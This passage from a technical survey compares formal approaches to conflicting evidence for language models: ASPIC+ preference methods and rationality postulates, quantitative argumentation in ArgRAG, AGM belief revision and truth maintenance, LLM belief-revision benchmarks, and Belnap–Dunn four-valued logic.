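An argument may use several rules of different strengths, so ranking the rules is not enough to rank arguments. ASPIC+ offers two standard methods. The last-link method compares only the last defeasible rules in each argument, or the premises if neither argument has any such rules. The weakest-link method compares all the defeasible rules and all the ordinary premises, and an argument is weaker if both its rules and its premises are weaker. If neither argument has defeasible rules, this method compares only the ordinary premises, and if neither has ordinary premises, it compares only the rules. In the usual version of either method, one set of rules or premises is weaker than another if it has a member that ranks below every member of the other.

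Modgil and Prakken show that the methods can disagree with an example about a professor who snores in a university library. There are three defeasible rules:

- *a*: someone who snores is misbehaving;
- *b*: someone who misbehaves may be denied access;
- *c*: a professor may not be denied access.

The rules are ordered *a* < *c* < *b*, from weakest to strongest. The premise that the person snores is less certain than the premise that the person is a professor.

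Under last link, the argument for denying access ends in *b* and the argument against it ends in *c*. Since *b* is stronger, the library may turn the professor away. Under weakest link, the comparison also includes the first argument's other rule, *a*, and its doubtful premise about snoring. Rule *a* is weaker than *c*, and the snoring premise is weaker than the professor premise, so the professor gets in.

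Last link seems right here because the conflict is between two rules about access, and doubt about what counts as misbehaviour has no bearing on which rule takes priority. Modgil and Prakken then give an example with the same structure but a different subject. Someone born in Scotland is probably Scottish, Scottish people tend to like whisky, and fitness lovers tend not to. In this case weakest link seems better, because doubt about whether the person is Scottish should carry over to the conclusion about whisky. They suggest last link for reasoning with norms and weakest link for reasoning about facts.

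A language model given conflicting documents is usually reasoning about facts, so it would need weakest link, which is harder to compute than last link. In *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Preferential Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+*, Lehtonen, Odekerken and colleagues prove that deciding grounded acceptance takes polynomial time under last link but is NP-hard under weakest link. Another difficulty is that a modest set of rules can generate exponentially many arguments. Under last link, they avoid listing these arguments by working directly with sets of premises and defeasible rules.

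### The married bachelor

Once arguments have conclusions, it becomes possible to ask whether the accepted conclusions are consistent. They need not be. Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, demonstrated this with an example about a man called John, using an early version of ASPIC without preferences:

- John wears something that looks like a wedding ring ⇒ John is married.
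- John often stays out late with friends ⇒ John is a bachelor.
- John is married → John has a wife.
- John is a bachelor → John does not have a wife.

The arguments for "has a wife" and "does not have a wife" attack each other. But nothing attacks the argument that John is married, because no rule has the conclusion "John is not married", and nothing attacks the argument that he is a bachelor. The grounded extension therefore contains both of these arguments, and the system's output is that John is a married bachelor. This set is conflict-free in Dung's sense because none of its members attacks another. It also contains no explicit contradiction, because "married" and "bachelor" are not formal negations of each other. The contradiction appears only when someone applies the strict rules to the output.

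Other systems of the time had similar problems. Caminada and Amgoud found that one by Prakken and Sartor handled the John example correctly but failed when three statements were jointly inconsistent but any two were compatible. This is true of the three reports that the minister was in Paris on Monday morning, in London that night, and in a single city all day. If the last report is certain, the system accepts all three. A third system, by García and Simari, handled that case but failed on a longer one.

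Caminada and Amgoud therefore proposed rationality postulates, which are conditions that any such system should satisfy. Let Concs(*E*) be the set of conclusions of the arguments in an extension *E*, and let Cl(*S*) be the set *S* together with everything that can be derived from it using the strict rules.

- Closure: Concs(*E*) = Cl(Concs(*E*)). If the system accepts that John is married, it also accepts that John has a wife.
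- Direct consistency: Concs(*E*) contains no statement together with its negation.
- Indirect consistency: Cl(Concs(*E*)) contains no statement together with its negation.

The same conditions apply to the conclusions that all extensions share. Closure and direct consistency together imply indirect consistency. The married bachelor example satisfies direct consistency but violates closure and indirect consistency. Modgil and Prakken add a fourth postulate, that an extension containing an argument also contains all its subarguments.

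### How ASPIC+ meets the postulates

The first part of the repair is to add missing strict rules. If φ₁, …, φₙ → ψ is a strict rule, its transpositions swap the negation of ψ with one of the φs:

φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁, ¬ψ, φᵢ₊₁, …, φₙ → ¬φᵢ

Transposing "married → has a wife" gives "no wife → not married", and transposing "bachelor → no wife" gives "has a wife → not a bachelor". The argument from the ring now extends to "not a bachelor", and the one from the late nights to "not married". Each extended argument attacks the other side, so the grounded extension no longer contains either "married" or "bachelor".

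Preferred semantics still goes wrong here. In the early system, an argument could rebut the conclusion of a strict step, so the argument for "bachelor" could directly attack the argument for "not a bachelor". "Married" and "bachelor" could then defend themselves separately and appear in the same preferred extension. Restricted rebutting, which ASPIC+ now includes, fixes this by banning rebuttals of the conclusions of strict steps. Anyone who accepts "bachelor" must then attack "married", the defeasible part of the argument against it. This gives two preferred extensions, one in which John is married and one in which he is a bachelor.

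Neither repair is sufficient alone. With restricted rebutting but no transpositions, the arguments for "has a wife" and "does not have a wife" could no longer attack each other, and the system would accept both.

With both repairs, ASPIC+ can handle the minister example. Suppose all three reports are ordinary premises of equal rank, with a strict rule that someone in Paris in the morning and in London at night was not in a single city all day. Transposition adds the other two rules, so any two reports yield an argument against the third. Each of the three preferred extensions accepts two reports and rejects one, while the grounded extension accepts none. If the reports differ in reliability, both link methods reject the least reliable one.

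Preferences can reintroduce inconsistency if a transposition is missing. Modgil and Prakken give a version of John's case in which the only strict rule is "married → not a bachelor", and the evidence for "married" is the weaker. The argument for "not a bachelor" attacks the argument for "bachelor", but the attack fails because the attacking argument is weaker. The argument for "bachelor" cannot attack back, because "not a bachelor" is a strict conclusion. The system therefore accepts both "bachelor" and "not a bachelor", which is a contradiction. Adding the transposed rule, "bachelor → not married", fixes this by allowing the stronger evidence for "bachelor" to defeat the argument for "married".

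For systems with ordinary negation, Modgil and Prakken prove that ASPIC+ meets all four postulates under any of Dung's semantics if three conditions hold:

- The strict rules are closed under transposition, or under a similar condition called contraposition.
- The axioms and everything that follows strictly from them are consistent.
- The preference ordering is "reasonable".

A reasonable ordering ranks arguments that are certain above fallible ones, and adding only strict steps and axioms to an argument does not change its rank. It also never ranks each of several arguments above the combined case that the others make against it. If each of the minister reports outranked the other two combined, every attack would fail and the system would accept all three. Last link and weakest link are both reasonable in this sense.

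Adding every classically valid inference as a strict rule would also supply the transpositions, but it would reintroduce explosion, because *p*, ¬*p* → ¬*q* is valid in classical logic for any *q*. Two arguments that disagree about the library could then combine into an argument against an unrelated claim about restaurants. Caminada and Amgoud recommend transposition partly for this reason. Transposition also adds few rules, at most *k* for a rule with *k* antecedents.

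As Li and colleagues point out, the postulates concern the effects of strict rules and do not constrain what defeasible rules should yield. A system could satisfy all four and still follow the rule "believe whichever page has more advertisements". The guarantee also requires someone to have written down the relevant strict rules, and ordinary texts rarely state that a building has only one closing time. In *Modelling Support Relations between Arguments in Debates*, Prakken notes that many structured theories presuppose a knowledge base from which to construct arguments, and that debates usually have no shared one. Retrieved web pages also lack one, so a language model or a programmer would have to supply it.

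### Giving arguments a number

ASPIC+ still gives no extra weight to the fact that ten web pages agree on 8. It compares arguments one at a time, so if the guide outranks each page, the guide defeats all ten. A theory needs some way to add arguments together if evidence is to accumulate.

*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) defines a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) as a quadruple (*A*, *Att*, *Sup*, β), where *A* is a finite set of arguments, *Att* and *Sup* are relations of attack and support with no pair in common, and β gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1. The base score represents how credible an argument is independently of the others. A gradual semantics is a rule that turns base scores into final strengths, written σ.

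Two common rules are DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. Both first combine the strengths of an argument's supporters and attackers into one number, then move its base score up or down. DF-QuAD multiplies:

*g*(*a*) = ∏ over attackers *b* of (1 − σ(*b*)) − ∏ over supporters *b* of (1 − σ(*b*))

σ(*a*) = β(*a*) + (1 − β(*a*)) · max(*g*(*a*), 0) − β(*a*) · max(−*g*(*a*), 0)

An empty product equals 1. Quadratic energy adds and subtracts, then passes the result through a function *h* that never reaches 1:

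*E*(*a*) = sum of supporters' strengths − sum of attackers' strengths

*h*(*x*) = max(*x*, 0)² / (1 + max(*x*, 0)²)

σ(*a*) = β(*a*) + (1 − β(*a*)) · *h*(*E*(*a*)) − β(*a*) · *h*(−*E*(*a*))

Under both rules, net support moves an argument's strength towards 1, net attack moves it towards 0, and an argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score. If the graph has no cycles, a program calculates each strength once, starting from the arguments that nothing attacks or supports. If it has cycles, the program adjusts all the strengths together in small steps until they stop changing. Han and colleagues also describe a version that gives each attack or support a weight, which separates the quality of evidence from its relevance to the claim.

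### The coffee example

ArgRAG is a fact-checking system that builds a QBAF from retrieved passages. A language model labels which passages support or contradict the claim and one another, and quadratic energy semantics is then used to compute their final strengths and that of the claim. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the system with the claim that drinking coffee improves cognitive performance. Evidence 1 describes how caffeine enhances attention and speeds up reactions. Evidence 2 reports studies in which moderate coffee drinking improved attention. Evidence 3 reports research in which caffeine did not improve reaction time. The system discards two other passages, on Alzheimer's disease and on antioxidants, as irrelevant.

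The claim and the evidence all start at 0.5. The evidence settles at 0.52, 0.61 and 0.39, and the strength of the claim follows:

- *E* = 0.52 + 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.74
- *h*(0.74) = 0.5476 / 1.5476 ≈ 0.354
- σ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.354 ≈ 0.677

Zhu and colleagues report 0.67. The difference comes from rounding or from stopping the calculation slightly early. ArgRAG accepts any claim that scores 0.5 or above, so it accepts this one.

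A user might think poorly of the studies behind Evidence 1 and highly of those behind Evidence 3, and change their base scores to 0.1 and 0.9. The evidence then settles at 0.09, 0.50 and 0.89:

- *E* = 0.09 + 0.50 − 0.89 = −0.30
- *h*(0.30) = 0.09 / 1.09 ≈ 0.083
- σ = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.083 ≈ 0.459

This matches the printed 0.46, and ArgRAG now rejects the claim. The user can see why the answer changed. But the answer depended on two numbers that do not come from the theory, and the original 0.5s were a neutral default, not a judgment of the studies.

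Readers can also infer the links between the passages from the strengths. Both sets of results fit a graph in which Evidence 1 and 2 support each other and Evidence 1 and 3 attack each other. But Zhu and colleagues' sample explanation says that Evidence 3 is rejected because of Evidence 2. If Evidence 2 also attacked Evidence 3, the strength of Evidence 3 would fall to about 0.23. The explanation therefore seems to name the wrong passage, and anyone with the formula can catch the error.

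### Comparing the formulas

Researchers compare gradual semantics by general properties, such as whether extra support always helps and whether attack and support have symmetrical effects. Zhu and colleagues report that strengths under DF-QuAD can saturate, which violates some of the conditions on extra support. If one supporter has strength 1, the product over supporters in the DF-QuAD formula is 0, so further supporters change nothing. The later Euler-based semantics removed this problem but treated attack and support asymmetrically. Quadratic energy avoids both problems and satisfies almost all the properties in the comparison, although DF-QuAD satisfies one that both quadratic energy and the Euler-based semantics violate. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the choice of semantics depends on the application.

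The ten web pages show how much the choice of formula can matter. Suppose the claim that the library closes at 8 has a base score of 0.5, with ten supporting pages and one opposing guide, each of strength 0.5. Under quadratic energy, *E* = 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 and the claim rises to 0.98. Under DF-QuAD it rises only to 0.75, and the guide's attack would keep it from going higher even with a thousand more supporting pages. The lower score would be preferable if all the pages had copied the same mistake, but neither formula accounts for whether they did.

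The rules also differ on withdrawn evidence. Under Dung's semantics, notice D defeats notice C, which then has no further effect. With every base score at 0.5, quadratic energy only lowers C to 0.40, so C continues to count against the web page. The guide ends at 0.46 and the page at 0.29, so the result still favours 5 even though the library has withdrawn its objection to the page. Even if D had strength 1, C would keep a strength of 0.25. DF-QuAD would reduce C to 0 in that case, so its saturation is an advantage when an authoritative source issues a retraction.

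### The cost of grading

Gradual semantics does not guarantee conflict-free acceptance. No extension in Dung's theory can contain two arguments that attack each other, but in a QBAF both can keep a fairly high strength. Suppose the guide and the web page each have a base score of 0.9 and attack each other. Under quadratic energy, both settle at a strength σ of about 0.64, the solution to σ + σ³ = 0.9. With its threshold of 0.5, ArgRAG would then accept both closing times. The same happens whenever the two base scores are equal and above 0.625. Under DF-QuAD, each strength would fall to 0.47, but if each argument also had one supporter of strength 0.9, the support and the attack would cancel and both would stay at 0.9.

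Defenders of QBAFs can reply that evidence comes in degrees. Zhu and colleagues present the method as a way of weighing arguments for and against a decision, and people who weigh evidence do not usually discard everything on the losing side. A small study that disagrees with three large ones should reduce confidence a little, but in Dung's semantics its attack can only succeed or fail. On this view, two middling strengths accurately reflect mixed evidence, and the mistake is treating any strength above 0.5 as acceptance.

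The reply is persuasive for the coffee claim. Evidence 1 and 3 conflict on reaction time, but the claim is about cognitive performance in general. Evidence 2 gives a reason to accept it that Evidence 3 does not contradict, so a strength of 0.67 is a fair summary. The reply is less persuasive for the library, which has only one closing time. The strengths of 0.64 for closing at 5 and 0.64 for closing at 8 cannot be probabilities, because the probabilities of two incompatible answers cannot add up to more than 1. A system could avoid asserting both by choosing the stronger answer, but it would then need a separate rule for when to withhold an answer because of a tie or near-tie.

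## Belief revision: changing beliefs as little as possible

A gradual semantics can leave two incompatible closing times above the threshold for acceptance. Belief revision rules this out because the agent keeps one consistent set of beliefs. The agent gives up old beliefs only when necessary. The standard theory, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), who set it out in *On the logic of theory change*.

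### Three ways to change a belief set

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set *K*, which already contains everything that follows from it. In symbols, *K* = Cn(*K*), where Cn(*K*) is the set of all classical consequences of *K*. No real agent believes every consequence of its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed reading *K* as what the agent is committed to believing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on *K*:

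- **Expansion** adds a sentence *p* and removes nothing: *K* + *p* = Cn(*K* ∪ {*p*}).
- **Contraction**, written *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p* and enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply *p*. It adds nothing.
- **Revision**, written *K* \* *p*, adds *p* and removes enough old beliefs to keep the result consistent.

Expansion leads to explosion when *K* already contains ¬*p*. Revision avoids this by making room first, which the Levi identity expresses:

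*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

AGM does not prescribe one revision operation. It lays down postulates that any rational one should satisfy, of which six are basic.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* \* *p* = Cn(*K* \* *p*) | The result contains all its own consequences |
| Success | *p* ∈ *K* \* *p* | The agent always accepts the new information |
| Inclusion | *K* \* *p* ⊆ *K* + *p* | The agent adds only *p* and what follows from *p* and the old beliefs |
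| Vacuity | If ¬*p* ∉ *K*, then *K* \* *p* = *K* + *p* | If *p* contradicts nothing, the agent gives up nothing |
| Consistency | *K* \* *p* is consistent if *p* is | Only a self-contradictory input produces a contradiction |
| Extensionality | If *p* and *q* are logically equivalent, *K* \* *p* = *K* \* *q* | Wording makes no difference |

Two supplementary postulates deal with conjunctions. Together they imply that if *q* is compatible with the result of learning *p*, then learning "*p* and *q*" has the same effect as learning *p* and then simply adding *q*.

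### Which belief to give up

*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) adapts an example of what the postulates leave undecided. Someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. The person infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal, then learns that it is in Brazil. They must give up at least one of the three original beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which.

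In AGM, the agent makes this choice by partial meet contraction. The remainders of *K* with respect to *p* are the largest subsets of *K* that do not imply *p*. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps only the beliefs that all of them share. If the three statements are the agent's only revisable beliefs, the remainders are the three possible pairs. If the function selects one pair, the agent gives up one statement. If it selects all three pairs, the agent gives up all three statements, because no statement belongs to every pair. Alchourrón and colleagues proved that partial meet contractions are exactly the operations that satisfy the basic postulates for contraction.

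The selection can come from an entrenchment ordering, in which *p* ≤ *q* means that *p* is at most as entrenched as *q*. The agent gives up the less entrenched beliefs first. Gärdenfors suggested that laws of nature should usually be more entrenched than single facts, because they explain more. If *p* implies *q*, the ordering must have *p* ≤ *q*, since the agent can't give up *q* and keep *p*. A conjunction must be no more entrenched than its least entrenched part, since giving up "*p* and *q*" means giving up *p* or *q*.

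Like the preferences in ASPIC+, the ordering has to come from outside the theory. Almeida and Casals note that AGM offers little guidance on how to obtain it from users, data or experts. They also report that revision is in general co-NP-complete, as is sceptical acceptance under stable semantics.

The AGM postulates also don't guarantee that beliefs change as little as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they allow an agent to discard every old belief whenever the new information contradicts any of them, so that *K* \* *p* = Cn({*p*}). Someone who learns that the library closes at 8 instead of 5 could also give up their belief about the capital of France and still satisfy the postulates. Later researchers added conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the new information.

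### The library example under revision

Suppose someone has read the printed guide (passage A) and believes that the library closes at 5. They believe more firmly that it has only one closing time. Together, these beliefs imply that it doesn't close at 8. Then they read the web page (passage B).

1. To make room for 8, they contract by "the library does not close at 8".
2. That sentence follows from "it closes at 5" and "it has one closing time", so one of these must go. The less entrenched belief is that it closes at 5.
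3. They add "it closes at 8".

They now believe 8. If they had read the web page first and the guide second, the same steps would have left them believing 5.

This follows from the success postulate, under which the new sentence is always accepted. Entrenchment determines only which old beliefs are given up to accommodate it. The later text therefore overrides the earlier one even when the earlier text is a careful guide and the later one a careless web page, just as it would if the two sources were equally good. An attacker who could plant a sentence at the end of the input would get it accepted too.

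Passage C, the library's notice that the web page is out of date, has surprisingly little effect. It does not contradict "the library closes at 8", so vacuity requires the reader to add C and give up nothing. The reader still believes the library closes at 8, even though that belief came from the outdated page. Passage D, which withdraws the notice, is also compatible with what the reader believes, so they add it too.

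The problem is that the belief set contains "it closes at 8" but not the source of that belief. More generally, *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) points out that after an agent learns *p*, the revised set includes *p* and its consequences, but not the statement that someone told the agent *p*.

### Letting the agent refuse

Non-prioritised revision drops the success postulate, so that an agent may reject new information. There are several versions:

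- In screened revision, the agent protects a core of beliefs and accepts an input only if it is consistent with them.
- In credibility-limited revision, the agent accepts an input only if it belongs to a set of credible sentences.
- In selective revision, the agent may accept part of an input, such as "it closes at 8 on some days" from a page that says it always does.
- In semi-revision, the agent accepts a contradictory input only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts.

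These policies are more sensible for reading the web, but they still depend on order. If the guide and the web page are equally good, semi-revision rejects whichever comes second, so the earlier text now wins. Credibility-limited revision sorts sentences, not sources, into credible and incredible, so it treats "it closes at 8" the same whether a librarian or a spam site asserts it. Merging, a related operation, treats the two sides equally because it combines two bodies of information without classing either as the new one.

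### Recording the reasons

Notice C can only affect the agent's belief that the library closes at 8 if the agent records why they hold it. They could hold three beliefs: the web page gives 8, the page is up to date, and if an up-to-date page gives 8 then the library closes at 8. C contradicts the second. But a belief set doesn't distinguish "it closes at 8" from the beliefs it came from, and AGM allows the agent to keep the conclusion after dropping the reason.

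Belief bases remove this loophole. A belief base is a set of sentences that need not contain its own consequences. It holds only beliefs that don't depend on others, and a derived belief is dropped when the beliefs it was derived from no longer support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, and Bob now expects the opposite.

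With a belief base, notice C does remove 8, but it does not bring back 5. When the reader accepted the web page, they had to delete a belief that supported the guide's time, perhaps that the guide is accurate. Discrediting the page later does not restore that belief, so the reader has no closing time, even though nothing now contradicts the guide.

Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, avoid the loss by never deleting anything. They store each statement with its reasons, mark it as in or out, and recompute the marks when something changes. A reason can require some statements to be in and others to be out. For example, "It closes at 8" might be in as long as "the web page gives 8" is in and "the web page is out of date" is out. When the guide and the page conflict, the system traces the contradiction to the assumptions behind it and switches one of them off. When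 notice C arrives, 8 is marked out, which ends the conflict and allows 5 to be in. When notice D arrives, C's claim is marked out, so 8 regains its reason and the conflict returns. This is the same effect as reinstatement, produced by a different mechanism. The system still needs some way to choose which assumption to switch off.

Records of support also help with AGM's most disputed postulate, recovery, which applies to contraction: *K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p*. If an agent removes a belief and then adds it back, all the original beliefs must return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample that could easily arise with retrieved documents. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then says that she had a child. Under recovery, the beliefs in the son and the daughter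 both return, even though they came only from the novel. They return because the belief set also contained "if she had a child, she had a son", a trivial consequence of her having had a son, and the contraction kept it. A belief base containing only the book's two claims would not have included that conditional, so the new source would restore only the belief that she had a child.

### Revising more than once

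AGM covers one revision at a time. It leaves open how the entrenchment ordering should look afterwards, although the next revision depends on it. The usual way to study the question is to rank possible worlds, meaning complete descriptions of how things might be, by how plausible the agent finds them. After learning *p*, the agent believes whatever holds in all the most plausible worlds where *p* is true. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in 1997:

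- **DP1:** If *q* implies *p*, then (*K* \* *p*) \* *q* = *K* \* *q*.
- **DP2:** If *q* implies ¬*p*, then (*K* \* *p*) \* *q* = *K* \* *q*.
- **DP3:** If *K* \* *q* implies *p*, then (*K* \* *p*) \* *q* implies *p*.
- **DP4:** If *K* \* *q* does not imply ¬*p*, then (*K* \* *p*) \* *q* does not imply ¬*p*.

The idea behind all four postulates is that learning *p* may move the *p*-worlds relative to the others, but should not change the order within the *p*-worlds or within the worlds where *p* is false. Under DP1, someone who learns that the library closes at 8 ends up with the same beliefs whether or not they had heard earlier that it is open in the evening. DP3 and DP4 ensure that hearing *p* earlier never makes *p* harder to believe later.

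DP2 is harder to accept. Suppose a page says that the library closes at 5 and also gives its telephone number, and the agent takes in both as one sentence. The agent then learns that the library closes at 8. This contradicts the sentence as a whole, so by DP2 the agent must end up as if they had never seen the page, losing the telephone number along with the wrong closing time.

If the agent learns the time and the number as separate sentences, the result depends on the revision policy. Conservative revision moves only the most plausible worlds that fit the new sentence to the front of the ranking. An agent with no prior opinions who learns a time of 5, then the number, then a time of 8 loses its belief in the number. Moderate revision moves every world that fits the new sentence ahead of every world that does not, so the agent keeps that belief. Radical revision excludes the worlds that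 do not fit, so an agent who had learned the time of 5 in this way could never accept 8.

### Does a language model's context fit the theory?

AGM revision requires an existing set of beliefs and a later input. A conversation in which a user corrects an earlier statement roughly fits this form, but a set of retrieved documents doesn't, because the documents arrive together, in an order that usually reflects the search ranking. If the model treated the last passage as the new information, its answer about the closing time would depend on that ranking.

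Consolidation suits retrieved documents better. It starts from an inconsistent belief base and removes enough sentences to make it consistent, without treating any as new. If the guide and the web page are equally good, the agent can select both remainders and keep only what they share, which includes neither time. Consolidation works only for belief bases because, by explosion, the only inconsistent belief set contains every sentence, so it doesn't show which beliefs the agent started with.

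New information can mean either that an old belief was wrong or that the world has changed. Theorists call changing a belief for the second reason "updating". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone knows that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. If they hear that it is the book, they should conclude that there is no magazine, but they should not conclude this if they hear that someone has since put a book there. Attaching a time to each sentence distinguishes the two cases. If a model had learned that Argentina were champions in 2025, it would have nothing to retract on learning that Spain were champions after the 2026 final, because the two dated claims do not contradict each other.

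It seems more useful to treat a language model's memory as a fallible source of separate claims, some of which may contradict each other, than to treat its parameters as the belief set. A model that gives contradictory answers to two wordings of a question violates extensionality. And if its answers express its beliefs, a logically closed set containing them would contain every sentence. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) does give something like a belief-set account of feed-forward networks whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Propositional logic can express what such a network computes, and a sequence of revisions and contractions that satisfy the Darwiche–Pearl approach can describe its training. But this result concerns the network's input-output behaviour and does not extend to language models.

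### Failing to revise

Experiments on models usually avoid the question of what is stored inside and treat the model's answers as its beliefs. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, did this with a test called Belief-R, which they based on a task from cognitive psychology. In one example, a model first reads that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she does have one. It should conclude that she will study late. Then it reads a third premise, which comes in one of two kinds:

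- The student will study late if the library stays open. Most people take this as a further requirement and retreat to "she may or may not study late".
- The student will study late if she has textbooks to read. Most people take this as another possible reason to study and keep their conclusion.

Belief-R has 1,074 questions on which the model should change its answer and 670 on which it should not. Five people labelled each candidate question, and Wilie and colleagues kept only those on which at least four agreed.

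They tested about 30 models. GPT-4 Turbo was right on 16.8% of the questions that required a changed answer and 86.7% of those that did not. Its average of 51.7% was the highest among the large models, but a model that never changed a correct first answer would average 50%. Mixtral 8x22B changed its answer more readily, scoring 35.4% on the first kind of question and 36.6% on the second, so it also gave up more conclusions it should have kept. Asking models to reason step by step made little difference on average.

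However, the low scores on the first kind of question may overstate the failure. In classical logic, "if the library stays open, she will study late" follows from "she will study late". An AGM agent who believes the conclusion is therefore already committed to the third premise, and vacuity requires them to keep the conclusion. The question also asks what "necessarily" follows, so a model that stands by its answer is correct given the premises as written. Belief-R's preferred answer depends on reading "if the library stays open" as "only if", as most people would in conversation. This makes Belief-R a poor test of whether models obey AGM, though it is a good test of whether they notice unstated exceptions.

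Later results are mixed. In *ArgGYM* (2026), a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-4B, almost never revised its conclusions on Belief-R when it should have, even after training on argumentation tasks. *DERELAB* (2026), which used a different test of defeasible reasoning, found that models with reasoning enabled clearly outperformed standard instruction-tuned ones, and that larger models outperformed smaller ones of the same family. Its hardest task was judging whether a new fact strengthened, weakened or did not affect a conclusion.

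### Revising too much

The opposite error appears when someone withdraws evidence. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests ten open-weight models on a simple selection task. The rule is to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the model should answer B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and repeats the question. The correct answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In a matching case, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

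Park and colleagues built similar pairs from three existing benchmarks. In bAbI, models work out where a person is after a series of movements, while in FOLIO and ProofWriter they decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. The table shows average accuracy after the withdrawal, first for direct answers and then for answers that followed a short explanation.

| Task | Accuracy before withdrawal | Answer should stay: direct | Answer should stay: explained | Answer should change: direct | Answer should change: explained |
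|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 100% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

On the selection task, the models could choose by score, since they did so in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change. But in more than half of the cases where it should stay the same, they abandoned the correct answer. The FOLIO results suggest a similar pattern. Whenever a FOLIO answer should change, it should change to "unknown", so a model that answered "unknown" after any premise was withdrawn would do well on those cases and badly on the rest. In the sample FOLIO case where the answer should stay the same, the withdrawn premise is about an unrelated person. On bAbI, by contrast, models that answered directly did worse when the answer should change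 than when it should stay the same.

Results varied widely between models. On the selection task, Qwen3-14B kept the right answer only 17.1% of the time but always changed its answer when it should have, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 91.1% and 96.8% of the time, respectively. All ten models are fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do much better.

Some of the written explanations suggest that the models misread the withdrawal. After the user withdrew one candidate's priority, some responses left that candidate out and compared the other two. AGM distinguishes contraction by *p* (here, ceasing to believe that B has priority) from revision by ¬*p* (coming to believe that B lacks it). These responses went further than either and treated the withdrawal as a disqualification. The wording may also explain why these models erred in the opposite direction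 from those on Belief-R. "Withdraw" makes the change explicit, while in Belief-R the model has to infer that the new premise matters.

A benchmark therefore needs both cases where removing a premise should change the answer and cases where it should not. Park and colleagues note that two earlier tests, ReviseQA and DeltaLogic, removed supporting premises only where the answer should change. A model could score perfectly on those items by changing its answer every time a premise was removed.

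Instructions did little to correct the habit. Across five of the models, an instruction to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points in cases where the answer should stay, compared with 1.4 points for a general request to be accurate. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) worked much better, raising average accuracy in those cases by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. But models trained only on the selection task gained 6.0 points on FOLIO, 5.8 on bAbI and 2.0 on ProofWriter, and Llama-3.1-8B got 10.8 points worse on FOLIO. Most of what they learned seems to have been specific to choosing candidates.

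## Paraconsistent logic: reasoning on without removing the contradiction

Paraconsistent logic leaves a contradiction in place and weakens the rules of inference so that a conflict about one subject doesn't spread to others. Belief revision, by contrast, removes the contradiction before any further reasoning. Supporters of paraconsistent logic argue that a reader often has no good basis for choosing what to delete, and that keeping both closing times on record avoids losing information.

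### Belnap's four values

The best-known system of this kind is the four-valued logic that Belnap proposed in *A Useful Four-Valued Logic* (1977) for computers with inconsistent records. J. Michael Dunn had already studied its mathematics in 1966. According to *On Many-logic modal structures and information-based logics* (2026), Belnap's new idea was to read the values as information, and the system is now called Belnap–Dunn logic.

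Call a sentence "told true" if at least one informant has asserted it, and "told false" if at least one has denied it. The computer records the two separately, so every sentence has one of four values:

- **true** (T): told true only
- **false** (F): told false only
- **both** (B): told true and told false
- **neither** (N): no informant has mentioned it

These values describe what the computer has heard, so nobody has to believe in real contradictions to use them.

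Blasio (2022), in *Revisiting the Dunn-Belnap logic*, treats each value as a set of classical truth values: {T}, {F}, {T, F} and ∅. Two orders then relate the values:

- In the **truth order**, *x* ≤ₜ *y* if *y* contains T whenever *x* does, and *x* contains F whenever *y* does. F is at the bottom and T at the top. B and N lie between them, and the order does not rank B against N.
- In the **information order**, *x* ≤ᵢ *y* if *x* ⊆ *y*. N is at the bottom and B at the top, with T and F unranked between them.

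As Panti explains in *Multi-valued Logics*, new reports can only move a sentence up the information order. If one informant asserts a sentence and another denies it, its value ends as B. The order of the reports doesn't affect the result, whereas in belief revision it does.

Negation swaps the two records, so not-*p* is told true if *p* is told false, and told false if *p* is told true. It turns T into F and F into T, and leaves B and N unchanged. "*p* and *q*" is told true if both parts are, and told false if at least one part is. "*p* or *q*" is told true if at least one part is, and told false if both are.

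| *p* and *q* | T | F | B | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | T | F | B | N |
| **F** | F | F | F | F |
| **B** | B | F | B | F |
| **N** | N | F | F | N |

| *p* or *q* | T | F | B | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | T | T | T | T |
| **F** | T | F | B | N |
| **B** | T | B | B | T |
| **N** | T | N | T | N |

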